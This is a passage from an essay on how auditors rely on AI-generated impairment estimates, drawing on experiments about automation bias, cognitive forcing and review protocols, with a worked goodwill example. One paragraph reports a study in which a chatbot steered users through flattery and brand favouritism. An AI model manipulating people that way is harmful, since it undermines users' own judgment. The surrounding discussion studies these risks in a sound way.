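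Managers might also choose an AI-generated figure because it looks objective. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online volunteers to value a house as if they owned it. Some had to decide whether to sell it, and others to report its value on a loan application. Each volunteer then received a valuation 6% below their own, from either an estate agent or a website's algorithm. Some also learned that 90% of the agent's or algorithm's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price.

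Among participants who filled in the loan application without being told the 90% accuracy rate, the average weight of advice was 0.72 for the algorithm and 0.58 for the estate agent. Adding the accuracy rate raised the agent's weight to 0.79 but left the algorithm's almost unchanged at 0.70. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people value an algorithm's apparent objectivity when others will scrutinise their answer, but that seeing a 90% accuracy rate also reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. In a supplementary experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. A finance chief might similarly favour an AI-generated discount rate because it is easier to defend to an auditor, though the evidence for that is weak because the participants were volunteers valuing a hypothetical house.

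### Why opposite mistakes can favour management

The auditor experiments conflict less than they seem to, because relying on AI too little and relying on it too much can have the same result. For the £150 million unit, an auditor could rely on AI too little by dismissing the audit firm's AI estimate of £129.1 million for value in use. An auditor could also rely on it too much by accepting the company's AI-generated estimate of £156.4 million because the memo is thorough, and in both cases the company books no loss.

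A general warning to distrust AI might therefore backfire. It could make auditors more careful with a company's AI-generated estimate, but it would also give them another reason to dismiss their own firm's AI when its estimate contradicts management's.

Part of the explanation may be that auditors prefer whichever conclusion causes less trouble. Disagreeing with management means an argument with the client, while accepting tidy automated work finishes the task. The goodwill experiment fits this explanation, because the sophisticated tool affected auditors' judgment only when the partner wanted less scepticism. Convenience can't explain everything, though, because Commerford's and Peters's comparison groups responded differently when the same evidence or work came from people. Perhaps auditors find evidence against management's figure easier to dismiss when it comes from a machine, and work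 that supports the figure easier to accept. An experiment could test this by having the same AI system support management's figure for some auditors and contradict it for others.

The results on aversion may also be out of date. Only 4% of the seniors in the bank experiment had worked with AI on an audit, and Ulla and Commerford collected their auditors' answers in 2021. The auditors in both experiments read about a fictional system rather than using one. Auditors in 2026 have much more experience with AI, which could make them trust it more but also exposes them to its mistakes. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which auditors who heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted evidence from AI more heavily than evidence from a human.

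No one appears to have published the most important experiment, which would give auditors a wrong estimate that favours management, tell some that the company's AI produced it and others that its finance staff did, and compare how often each group challenged it. *A Blockchain Halo?* comes closest, but the client's technology was unrelated to its projections. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie varied whether the company used AI, but they studied executives, not auditors. Researchers also don't seem to have compared what happens when an audit firm's own AI approves a wrong impairment figure with what happens when a human specialist approves it.

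In theory, auditors could be either more or less suspicious of a company's AI-generated estimate than of the same figure from its finance team. Algorithm aversion should make them more suspicious, and automation bias should make them less so. Both predictions assume that the auditor knows AI was involved.

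## Why junior staff defer and later reviewers miss it

The first auditor to examine a company's impairment memo is usually an associate or a senior with a few years' experience at most. They may accept a wrong AI-generated figure because they know too little to see the flaw, have no hours left to investigate it, have a boss who wants the work finished, or expect a worse appraisal if their questions lead nowhere. Managers and partners review the work later, but they often start from the same memo and can miss the same error. Most research on these pressures predates generative AI, so it covers how auditors respond to bosses and budgets but not how they respond to AI.

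### Knowing too little to see the flaw

Suppose the memo calls a 9% discount rate cautious because the company borrows at 6%. A junior can confirm both numbers in an hour. But a junior who doesn't know why a loan rate is the wrong comparison will accept it as support for the discount rate, and so will have no doubts to raise or keep quiet about.

Deferring to the AI may even be sensible for a junior auditor. In the valuation benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the best AI agent passed more of the judgment items than junior analysts did. Those analysts were not auditors, but a junior auditor who overrode the AI whenever they disagreed might well make the estimates worse on average. However, the junior cannot tell from the memo which judgments are good and which are bad.

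### Time budgets

Audit firms budget hours for each part of the work. A junior who has ten hours for the impairment test and spends nine tracing inputs and redoing calculations has one hour left to read a year of board minutes. The junior can ask for more time, sign off the test unfinished, or finish it at home without recording the hours. Unrecorded hours make this year's budget look adequate when the firm plans next year's audit.

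*Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* found that supervisors and managers were less likely than seniors and staff to underreport their time or sign off work prematurely. Juniors may feel more pressure from time budgets, or they may do more of the budgeted work. In a statement carried by Columbia Law School, the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted that scepticism can prolong an audit and warned that time pressure at any level of the team can harm audit quality.

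In the experiments with pathologists and chatbot users, short deadlines barely changed how often people followed wrong AI advice. An hours budget differs from a short deadline because it can lead a junior to skip a check instead of rushing it. AI could relieve the pressure by drafting the documentation, but if the firm then cuts the budget by the hours saved, the junior will still have only an hour for the meeting minutes.

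### Obedience to superiors

Lord and DeZoort (2001), in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses*, gave auditors a case in which the recorded value of a client's equipment was materially misstated, meaning the error was large enough to matter to people who use the accounts. Auditors were more willing to sign off on the balance when a superior in their firm pressed them to. The case did not involve AI, but it is similar to an impairment review because companies also test equipment for impairment.

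Later studies agree that superiors have this influence but disagree about colleagues. *The impact of social influence pressures, commitment, and personality on judgments* (Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand, 2017) found that pressure from partners impaired auditors' judgments in Japan, while pressure from colleagues had no significant effect. *TEKANAN PENGARUH SOSIAL DALAM MENJELASKAN HUBUNGAN MORAL REASONING* (Faisal) repeated the test with 92 students on an Indonesian professional accounting course, and both kinds of pressure made them more willing to sign off a misstated balance. *The Impact of Social Influence Pressure on the Ethical Decision Making* (Clayton and Staden, 2015) surveyed accountants in Australia and New Zealand online and found that both kinds influenced them too. Accountants with a strong commitment to their profession or employer were less likely to give in.

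A superior's request can influence a decision about as much as an order. In *The effect of CEO social influence pressure on CFO financial reporting decisions* (Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2014), 69 chief financial officers of public companies decided on an inventory adjustment. The chief executive then asked some of them to revise it and demanded that others do so. The request changed decisions about as much as the demand did, even though the officers who received it reported feeling no more pressure than those who weren't asked to revise anything. A partner who says "can we close impairment today?" may have a similar effect on a junior without either of them noticing.

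The firm's culture probably affects how far juniors go along with this. *Dysfunctional Auditor Behavior* (2014) found that factors such as the ethical tone set by a firm's management and staff auditors' relationships with their seniors influence whether staff follow a supervisor's suggestion that breaks auditing standards. If the partner has praised the firm's AI tool, questioning its output could feel like questioning the partner. The goodwill experiment with 84 auditors is consistent with this, since the description of the analytics tool affected their judgment only when the partner wanted less scepticism.

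### The career cost of asking questions

A junior who ignores these pressures and investigates may still get a lower performance rating for it. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, had 96 audit seniors rate a fictional staff member, Sam, who noticed inconsistent evidence about a division's revenue, did extra testing and went over budget. In one version, the division had moved some operations overseas, which explained the inconsistency. In the other, Sam found that the overseas operation was recording revenue too early. Sam started with the same evidence and made the same decisions in both versions, but the seniors gave a lower rating when the testing found no misstatement. Psychologists call this an outcome effect because knowing the result changes how people judge the earlier decision.

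Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the effect in a paper also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, which tested 89 more experienced audit seniors from two large firms. On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 means "met expectations", Sam averaged 3.26 after finding a misstatement and 1.65 after finding none. The original study's averages were 3.18 and 1.69.

Sam therefore scored above expectations even when the investigation found nothing, so "penalty" here means less praise. The gap could still matter if Sam competes for promotion with colleagues whose investigations happened to find something. The replication had no version in which Sam ignored the inconsistency, so it can't show whether investigating leads to a lower rating than keeping quiet.

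Obvious remedies have failed. Sam's rating still depended on the outcome even when Sam had consulted the supervisor, or when the client's audit committee strongly supported the auditors. Writing the reason for the extra hours into the budget file made supervisors more likely to see them as a normal cost, but didn't significantly change the ratings. According to North Carolina State University (2021), Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in three experiments that rewarding justified but fruitless scepticism can even make auditors less sceptical on later tasks that contain warning signs. They suggest that an unexpected reward makes auditors reluctant to risk what they have gained.

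More accurate AI could make this problem worse. Suppose an AI system gets 19 out of 20 estimates right and a junior investigates all 20. Supervisors who judge by results will see 19 wasted investigations and one success. If a less accurate system got ten of the 20 wrong, they would see ten successes and rate the same junior much more highly for the same work.

AI might also make it easier to raise a problem. *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me* reports that auditors were more likely to speak up about an audit issue when a generative AI chatbot was used, especially if they worked remotely. The abstract gives no figures, and speaking up about an issue is not the same as rejecting an estimate that the AI itself produced.

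### Whether juniors defer more than seniors

The best field evidence on this comes from Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, although it concerns bookkeeping. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, in accounting software that used generative AI to suggest how to classify each transaction, with a confidence score for each suggestion. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions the software had flagged as uncertain. An impairment memo may carry no such flag, which would make errors even harder for junior staff to spot.

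*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes Choi and Xie's finding that more experienced accountants used AI slightly more for classifying transactions and slightly less for accruals. Accruals record income or costs before the cash is received or paid and often need estimates, so they are the closest thing in the study to an impairment figure.

These results don't establish that juniors are the weak point. The companies chose to use the software, so Choi and Xie had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. *Some good news for human accountants* reports that only nine of the 277 accountants surveyed worked for the partner firm that supplied the detailed task data, so the comparisons by experience may depend on few people. In a passage quoted by CFO Dive, Choi and Xie also say that less experienced accountants may under-use the AI's suggestions as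 well as over-rely on them. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions. In a small randomized pilot experiment, those with AI help worked faster and more accurately, so following the AI mostly helped.

The difference was clearer among radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy much more among inexperienced radiologists than among very experienced ones, though the experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell considerably. Bishop and colleagues found a similar pattern among finance chiefs under pressure from above. Those with more accounting experience were less likely to revise their adjustments, but the group as a whole still gave way to the pressure.

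Senior auditors might make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI evidence, since highly experienced auditors can be averse to AI-supported advice (Yamoah, 2026). Juniors probably defer to AI more than their bosses do, but nobody appears to have tested this by giving associates and partners the same wrong AI-generated estimate.

### How reliance could stop skills from forming

Today's juniors will be reviewing impairment tests in ten years. The theory of technology dominance, which Arnold and Sutton proposed in 1998, is about when people rely on a decision aid and how that reliance affects their skills. As Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) summarise it in *AI Use in Auditing*, people rely on an aid less when they have expertise in the task, and more when the task is complex, when they know the aid well, and when it works in a way that matches their own thinking. A new associate with an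 impairment memo could meet every condition for heavy reliance. Valuation is hard and unfamiliar, the associate may have used the same AI tool daily since joining, and the memo follows the steps the associate learned in training.

According to the theory, heavy reliance then erodes skill. Experienced people can forget how to do work they no longer practise, and newcomers may never learn it. An associate who has built a value-in-use model by hand has seen a half-point change in growth wipe out the headroom. Someone who has only reviewed finished models may be able to define terminal value but have no feel for how sensitive it is to its assumptions. A 2023 update of the theory predicts more harm when people heavily use systems whose workings they can't see.

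Studies of older software give the theory some support. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite tests from 2005 and 2014 that backed most of its original claims. They also cite a 2011 study by Seow, in which novices who searched for weaknesses in a company's controls by themselves found more than novices who relied on a system. In research by Dowling and Leech, new auditors who had to use their firm's audit software felt they were better auditors because it made the work easier. Other researchers found that employees could no longer do a task after their employer withdrew the system that had helped them with it.

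It is much less clear whether AI is now doing this to auditors. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, and two technology specialists. Most interviewees thought their firms had the risk under control because the firms kept AI to narrow tasks, usually left its use optional, and trained juniors in the technology. The researchers found no loss of competence, though several interviewees feared that bored juniors would become complacent and eventually lose skills for good.

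One Big Four partner said that the skills juniors need for repetitive tasks could become obsolete without harm, but that auditors would lose experience if firms gave AI the work that needs judgment. Seethamraju and Hecimovic give management's impairment assumptions as an example of work where auditors should keep their expertise. The interviews are useful evidence of what firms worry about but weak evidence about juniors, because most interviewees were senior and had reason to defend their firms' choices. The firms were also using narrower tools than the agents KPMG began rolling out in 2026.

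Relying on AI might also reduce juniors' motivation to question things. Holmstrom and Peters expect generative AI to leave auditors with less control over their work, fewer chances to learn by doing it, and less contact with colleagues. They cite earlier research in which auditors who were more interested in the work itself considered more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Their proposed experiments would also test whether getting auditors to think about what they enjoy in their work offsets any harm. No results seem to be available yet.

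Evidence from other workers partly supports this. In four online experiments with 3,562 people, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that working with generative AI improved performance but reduced people's interest in the work itself. People also felt more bored when they moved on to a task without AI, according to *Research* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article. A junior's next task without AI could be reading the board minutes. But the participants were not auditors, and Peters found no sign that auditors' lower scepticism towards automated work spread to later tasks.

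### Fewer juniors, and other ways to train them

Firms may also have fewer juniors to train. In August 2025, Business Insider reported on an internal PwC presentation about hiring in the United States. According to Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring*, PwC projected that it would hire 32% fewer entry-level associates in the 2028 financial year than in 2025, down from 3,242 to 2,197. Entry-level hires in audit would fall by 39%, from 1,676 to 1,015 (SightsIn Plus, 2025).

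The 2028 figures are one firm's forecast, which it can still change. But PwC confirmed that it was lowering its campus hiring targets, and its US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said in 2026 that the firm had hired fewer accountants and consultants than two years earlier, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. AI is only part of the explanation. The presentation also pointed to offshoring, and PwC's UK chief mainly blamed weak productivity for a smaller graduate intake there (Fortune, 2025).

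The managers in Commerford and Holman's insurance experiment had about seven years' experience, so hiring fewer juniors in 2028 would mean fewer managers promoted from within in about 2035. This may not matter if AI has reduced the need for managers by then. A smaller group of juniors might also get more of their managers' attention. But firms risk cutting training jobs before they know how much human review they will need.

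Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, wants firms and universities to replace some of the lost experience with mock audits, much as pilots train on flight simulators. He argues in The Daily Upside's *Accounting's AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* that people can't spot an AI system's mistakes unless they know the right answer. He also thinks firms should test candidates and staff without AI, because students who use it to get correct answers may overestimate how much they understand.

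His proposal is an informed but untested opinion, though simulation does have an advantage for impairment. On a live audit, a junior rarely finds out whether a terminal value was right. A trainer who writes a mock file can hide the lost customer in the minutes and show the junior the same afternoon what they missed. In Skitka's flight simulator work, teaching students about automation errors did not reduce omissions, which suggests that these exercises should concentrate on them.

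Mock files probably can't replace all on-the-job learning. Early findings in the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* suggest that accountants also develop judgment through site visits, client meetings and mentoring. Firms already have a duty to give audit work to competent people, but no one seems to have compared the judgment of auditors trained on simulations with that of auditors who learned on the job.

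### One memo and three reviewers

Suppose the AI-written memo for the £150 million unit omits the customer who has given notice, so it shows £6.4 million of headroom when the company should report a loss of £1.4 million.

An audit senior starts with the memo. The senior matches the growth rate to a trade body's report, compares the discount rate with a benchmark, redoes the arithmetic and writes a working paper that lists a source for every assumption. The manager has dozens of papers to review, and this one has no open questions. The manager asks about the discount rate, because that is where problems usually are, and the senior answers with the memo's explanation. The partner then reads a summary that gives the headroom and states that the evidence supports the assumptions. All three have reviewed the estimate without opening the board minutes.

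Each later reviewer sees less of the original evidence. The partner may also count the two earlier sign-offs as separate support for the figure, although both depend on the memo. The Danish physicians made a similar mistake when they treated overlapping test results as independent. Even at senior levels, information can fail to reach the right reviewer. At N Brown, the audit partner had an email that cast doubt on the company's motives for changing its method, but KPMG's technical department approved the method without seeing the email.

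A simple calculation shows how much this overlap could matter. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all three in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases. Now suppose that in 60% of cases all three lean on the memo and act as a single reviewer, so that they either all catch the error or all miss it, with equal chances. In the other 40%, they work independently:

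0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35

So 35% of errors get through, nearly three times as many, although each reviewer is as careful as before. The table shows how this share changes with more or less overlap, and with a fourth reviewer who relies on the memo as the others do.

| Cases in which everyone leans on the memo | Errors that pass three reviewers | Errors that pass four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
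| 0% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 60% | 35% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how often audit reviewers miss errors in impairment tests, or how often they miss the same ones. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. With 60% overlap, a fourth reviewer hardly helps. If the three reviewers were more careful and each missed 40% of errors instead of 50%, the share that gets through would fall from 35% to about 27%. Cutting the overlap to 20% instead would lower that share to 20%, as long as relying less on the memo didn't make each reviewer miss more errors.

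In practice, reviewers are unlikely to miss exactly the same errors, because they know different things. A partner who hears about the lost customer at an audit committee meeting could catch the omission without reading the memo any more closely than the senior did.

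## Review procedures that require an independent judgment first

One way to make reviewers less dependent on the same AI-written memo is to have one of them choose a growth rate, a discount rate and a value before opening it. Experiments with volunteers give this idea some support, but recent tests of similar measures have had mixed results. One experiment with auditors found that those who made their own estimate first could still be influenced by management.

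### Why the order of work matters

A reviewer who has read that value in use is £156.4 million can't ignore that figure, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008) found that management's rating of the severity of an internal control problem influenced auditors' own ratings. The experiment's design allowed them to conclude that this influence was unintentional, so simply telling auditors to disregard management's view is unlikely to work.

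Changing the task did reduce the influence. Earley and colleagues asked auditors to assess and document how likely the problem was to affect the accounts, and how large the effect would be. A reviewer who has already seen an impairment figure could do something similar by writing down their own growth rate and discount rate, with reasons for each, instead of ticking off management's assumptions one at a time.

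Companies often show auditors several estimates to demonstrate that they considered alternative assumptions. In an experiment that Mccune (2017) describes in *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows*, practising auditors estimated the cost of a fire at a fictional company. They all saw the same range of possible costs and a set of the company's own estimates. The researchers concluded that information from management can influence and mislead auditors. An AI system can produce 20 scenarios in a minute, and even if they all use discount rates near 9%, a reviewer may take them as evidence that management considered the alternatives.

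### The first test of cognitive forcing with AI

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see advice. Doctors have used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI suggestions in an online experiment with 199 adults in the United States.

Participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it suggested replacing a different one.

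Some participants had no help from AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The researchers also tested three forms of cognitive forcing, in which participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

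| Average result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient and the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people who used cognitive forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. It also made no significant difference to overall performance, because people made slightly worse use of the AI when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce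 Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that the forcing steps reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

At these rates, cognitive forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Accepting a bad estimate may leave a material error in the accounts, which is worse than wasting some hours doubting a good one, so the extra step could be worthwhile even if the AI were wrong much less often.

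Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and less willingness to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted their system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses a review tool based on staff preference could therefore end up with one that does little to prevent over-reliance.

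The benefit was also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people pause and think, but it doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. A 2019 study by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, gives some separate support for answering first. People made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

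### Later tests

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. They tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, so withholding part of the explanation evidently did not help by itself.

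Other studies had worse results for cognitive forcing. In a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, it failed to counteract a biased AI's influence on decisions about mental health emergencies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites that result and reports a similar failure among 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, but when people also had to write a response to the warning, the researchers found no detectable benefit over no protection.

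With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People wrote their responses after seeing the chatbot's message, so the experiment did not test whether committing to an answer first helps. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about forms that ask reviewers to "explain why you agree". The researchers suggest that writing may have distracted people from examining the message, or led them to rationalise what they were already inclined to do, but they tested neither explanation.

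Interrupting reviewers too often can also be harmful. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. An audit system that required an independent estimate for every small provision could have the same effect.

### What audit experiments add

The experiments so far used volunteers on short tasks. Research on auditors has tested several ways to make them think independently about estimates, but those estimates came from management rather than AI.

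Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) report a finding that complicates the case for having auditors estimate first. In *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management’s Biasing Influence?*, auditors who made an independent estimate after learning what management wanted were less influenced by it, while those who made their estimate before learning this remained open to the influence. The researchers attribute this to a recency effect, the tendency to give more weight to the latest information, which for auditors who estimated first was management's preference.

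In a further experiment, auditors who made no estimate gave more weight to the information that came first. The abstract of a later version, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management Preferences?*, reports the same pattern. Some auditors may be less prone to recency effects, which occur when people give too much weight to the latest information. In *Professional skepticism and auditor judgment*, experienced auditors who scored higher on the parts of a scepticism scale about examining evidence were less likely to show this bias when information arrived one piece at a time.

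These results suggest that making an estimate first is not enough, and that a reviewer should return to the estimate, and to the evidence behind it, after reading management's memo. No one appears to have tested that combination. The results don't mean that auditors should read the memo first, because an estimate made after seeing its figure of £156.4 million may not be independent.

Other experiments changed how auditors think instead of when they estimate. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, put auditors in a deliberative mindset, the open-minded state of someone still weighing a decision. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates because they used more of the contradictory information from different parts of the audit. According to a summary by Professional Judgment Matters (2015), further analysis indicated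 that they were thinking differently and not just working harder. Auditors who check a model piece by piece need to connect evidence this way, for example by linking a customer's notice in the board minutes to the sales forecast.

An auditor who notices a problem must also act on it. *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks* found that a deliberative mindset helped auditors make sceptical judgments, while an implemental mindset, in which someone is carrying out a decision already made, helped them take sceptical action. A reviewer might therefore need to weigh the evidence with an open mind first, then switch to a definite plan for confronting management. Mindset effects can also be hard to predict. Hong (2019), in *How Does "Fit" Versus "Non-fit" Affect Audits of Estimates?*, expected auditors to judge estimates better when their mindset was compatible with their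 focus, but found the opposite.

A simple change to documentation seems more practical. In *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions*, Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) had some auditors concentrate on documenting evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion, and others on evidence for and against it. The auditors who documented both sides were less dismissive of evidence that contradicted management, evaluated a biased estimate better, and took better action afterwards. The researchers found that the instruction changed how auditors interpreted the contrary evidence, not just how much of it they wrote down. Peters similarly found that thinking of counterarguments made auditors trust automated work less.

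Auditors can also judge the quality of a test before they see its result. In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) gave audit seniors a crude method for predicting a client's interest revenue. The client's figure contained a material error. The seniors considered the method stronger evidence when its prediction happened to agree with that figure, and they lowered their opinion of it after a more detailed calculation revealed the error. Of 68 other auditors asked which result they would rather see, 56 chose no significant difference.

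In a second experiment, auditors who described the method's weaknesses before calculating the result gave it less weight than auditors who did not. The same step made no difference to graduate auditing students, probably because they knew too little about what makes such a method reliable. An experienced manager could list what an AI-generated memo can't prove before reading its conclusion, but this may not help a new associate much.

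The auditor also has to be willing to use the independent estimate. In Holmstrom's warranty experiment, auditors rated the likelihood of a misstatement on an 11-point scale, with a higher rating meaning they gave the independent estimate more weight. Among auditors who used the opaque tool, those with some experience of warranties averaged 4.1 if they had chosen none of its inputs and 5.4 if they had chosen one. Those with little experience of warranties averaged 6.5 and 5.2, respectively.

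Holmstrom suggests that inexperienced auditors who had no part in the estimate may have relied on it blindly. If so, choosing an input could make experienced auditors more willing to use a good estimate and inexperienced ones less willing to accept any estimate they are given. But each of these groups had only 12 to 23 people, and the difference among the experienced auditors could be due to chance.

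### The Adaptive Collaboration Protocol

The most detailed proposal for using this research in accounting is the Adaptive Collaboration Protocol in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026). The protocol sets out the steps for a single accounting judgment and the record the accountant must keep.

Before starting, the team divides the work into small units and decides whether a person or the AI should lead each one. An AI system might lead a discounted cash-flow calculation with fixed inputs, because anyone can check the answer by recalculating it. A person should choose the discount rate, because that requires weighing several defensible answers. The AI's role there is to argue for alternatives. The AI must not both set an acceptable range and certify that its own value falls within it.

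The protocol then has four stages.

In Stage A, the independent estimate, the accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The software hides the AI's output until the accountant has saved this record.

**Stage B: AI output.** The accountant sees the AI's conclusion, with a reason for each claim and a link to the place in the evidence meant to support it. A separate panel lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change the recommendation. The accountant must be able to open each source, because a source the AI cites may not support the claim.

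In Stage C, verification, the accountant rates agreement with the AI from 1 to 7. The accountant also states in writing what evidence only one of them consulted and where their reasoning differs, and must record an exception for any unsupported or disputed claim. In some versions, the accountant can then challenge the AI and keep its replies in the record.

In Stage D, the accountant signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the AI's. The record must state whether the accountant resolved each exception, accepted it for a stated reason, or withheld a decision.

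The option to withhold a decision is valuable because people with access to AI rarely say that they don't know. Huang, Xiao and Wang illustrate this option with a hypothetical loan portfolio of 1,000,000. With a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on each default, the expected loss is 12,000. The record includes that figure but no conclusion about the bank's allowance, because nobody has established whether the forecasts behind the figure are adequate.

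No one has shown that the protocol improves judgments, as its designers acknowledge. They had two people classify 20 invented cases and tested whether software could detect missing or out-of-order steps. The two people agreed on the stage of work in all 20 cases and on the type of thinking required in 18. This agreement is evidence that others can apply the scheme consistently, but a team could follow every step and still approve a bad estimate.

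Huang, Xiao and Wang propose an experiment that would compare accountants working alone with accountants who get AI advice, AI advice plus verification, or both of these plus a chance to challenge the AI. Everyone would make an independent estimate first, so the results could not answer the main question here, which is whether that first step (Stage A) helps. The researchers acknowledge that testing it would require additional groups.

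### Applying the procedure to the £150 million unit

Suppose an audit manager follows these steps for the £150 million unit. The manager has not opened the AI-generated model or memo, but has the budget, the board minutes, a trade body's forecast of 2% growth, and market data suggesting that investors in similar businesses want a pre-tax return of about 10%. Applied to the budgeted cash flows, these rates give a value in use of £129.1 million.

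The manager also records a reasonable range for the discount rate, from 9.5% to 10.5%. With growth at 2%, that gives values from about £121 million to £138 million, all below the carrying amount. Setting the range now keeps the manager from basing it on management's rate, as KPMG's specialists did at N Brown.

The manager then opens the memo and finds a value in use of £156.4 million, which is £27.3 million higher. Both calculations use the same cash flows, so the whole gap comes from the discount rate and the long-term growth rate. Changing them one at a time shows how much each contributes:

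| Discount rate | Long-term growth | Value in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (manager) | 2.0% (manager) | £129.1m | £20.9m impairment |
| 9% (AI) | 2.0% (manager) | £147.7m | £2.3m impairment |
| 10% (manager) | 2.5% (AI) | £135.5m | £14.5m impairment |
| 9% (AI) | 2.5% (AI) | £156.4m | £6.4m headroom |

Changing the discount rate first adds £18.6 million, and then changing the growth rate adds £8.8 million (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). If the manager changed the growth rate first, that would add only £6.4 million, and the discount rate would add £20.9 million. The split depends on the order because the effect of each rate depends on the other. In either order, the discount rate accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap.

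The larger part is a sensible place to start, but the manager has to check both of the AI's assumptions. The unit has headroom only if both hold, so the company has to book a loss if the evidence supports the manager's figure for either one. Looking for evidence on two specific numbers is a much clearer task than deciding whether a 30-page memo is convincing.

Suppose the manager finds that the 10% rate came from companies riskier than this unit, and that good market evidence supports 9%. But the trade body's report gives 2.5% growth only as an optimistic case. Before concluding, the manager goes back to the original estimate and the evidence for it, so that the AI's argument is not the last thing considered. The final value is £147.7 million, and the company books a loss of £2.3 million.

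The manager has moved about 68% of the way towards the AI's figure, but new evidence justified the change. The record lets a reader distinguish this from over-reliance. Researchers use the same sequence to measure reliance on AI, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). An audit firm that kept such records could see how far its reviewers usually move towards the AI's figure and whether they give reasons.

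Comparing the two figures can't reveal a mistake they share. If a customer who provides 5% of the cash flows has given notice, and neither calculation allows for it, both values are 5% too high, but correcting them would reduce the gap only from £27.3 million to £25.9 million. The manager therefore also needs to form a view of the cash flows in Stage A, by reading the board minutes and comparing past budgets with results.

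### Objections and limits

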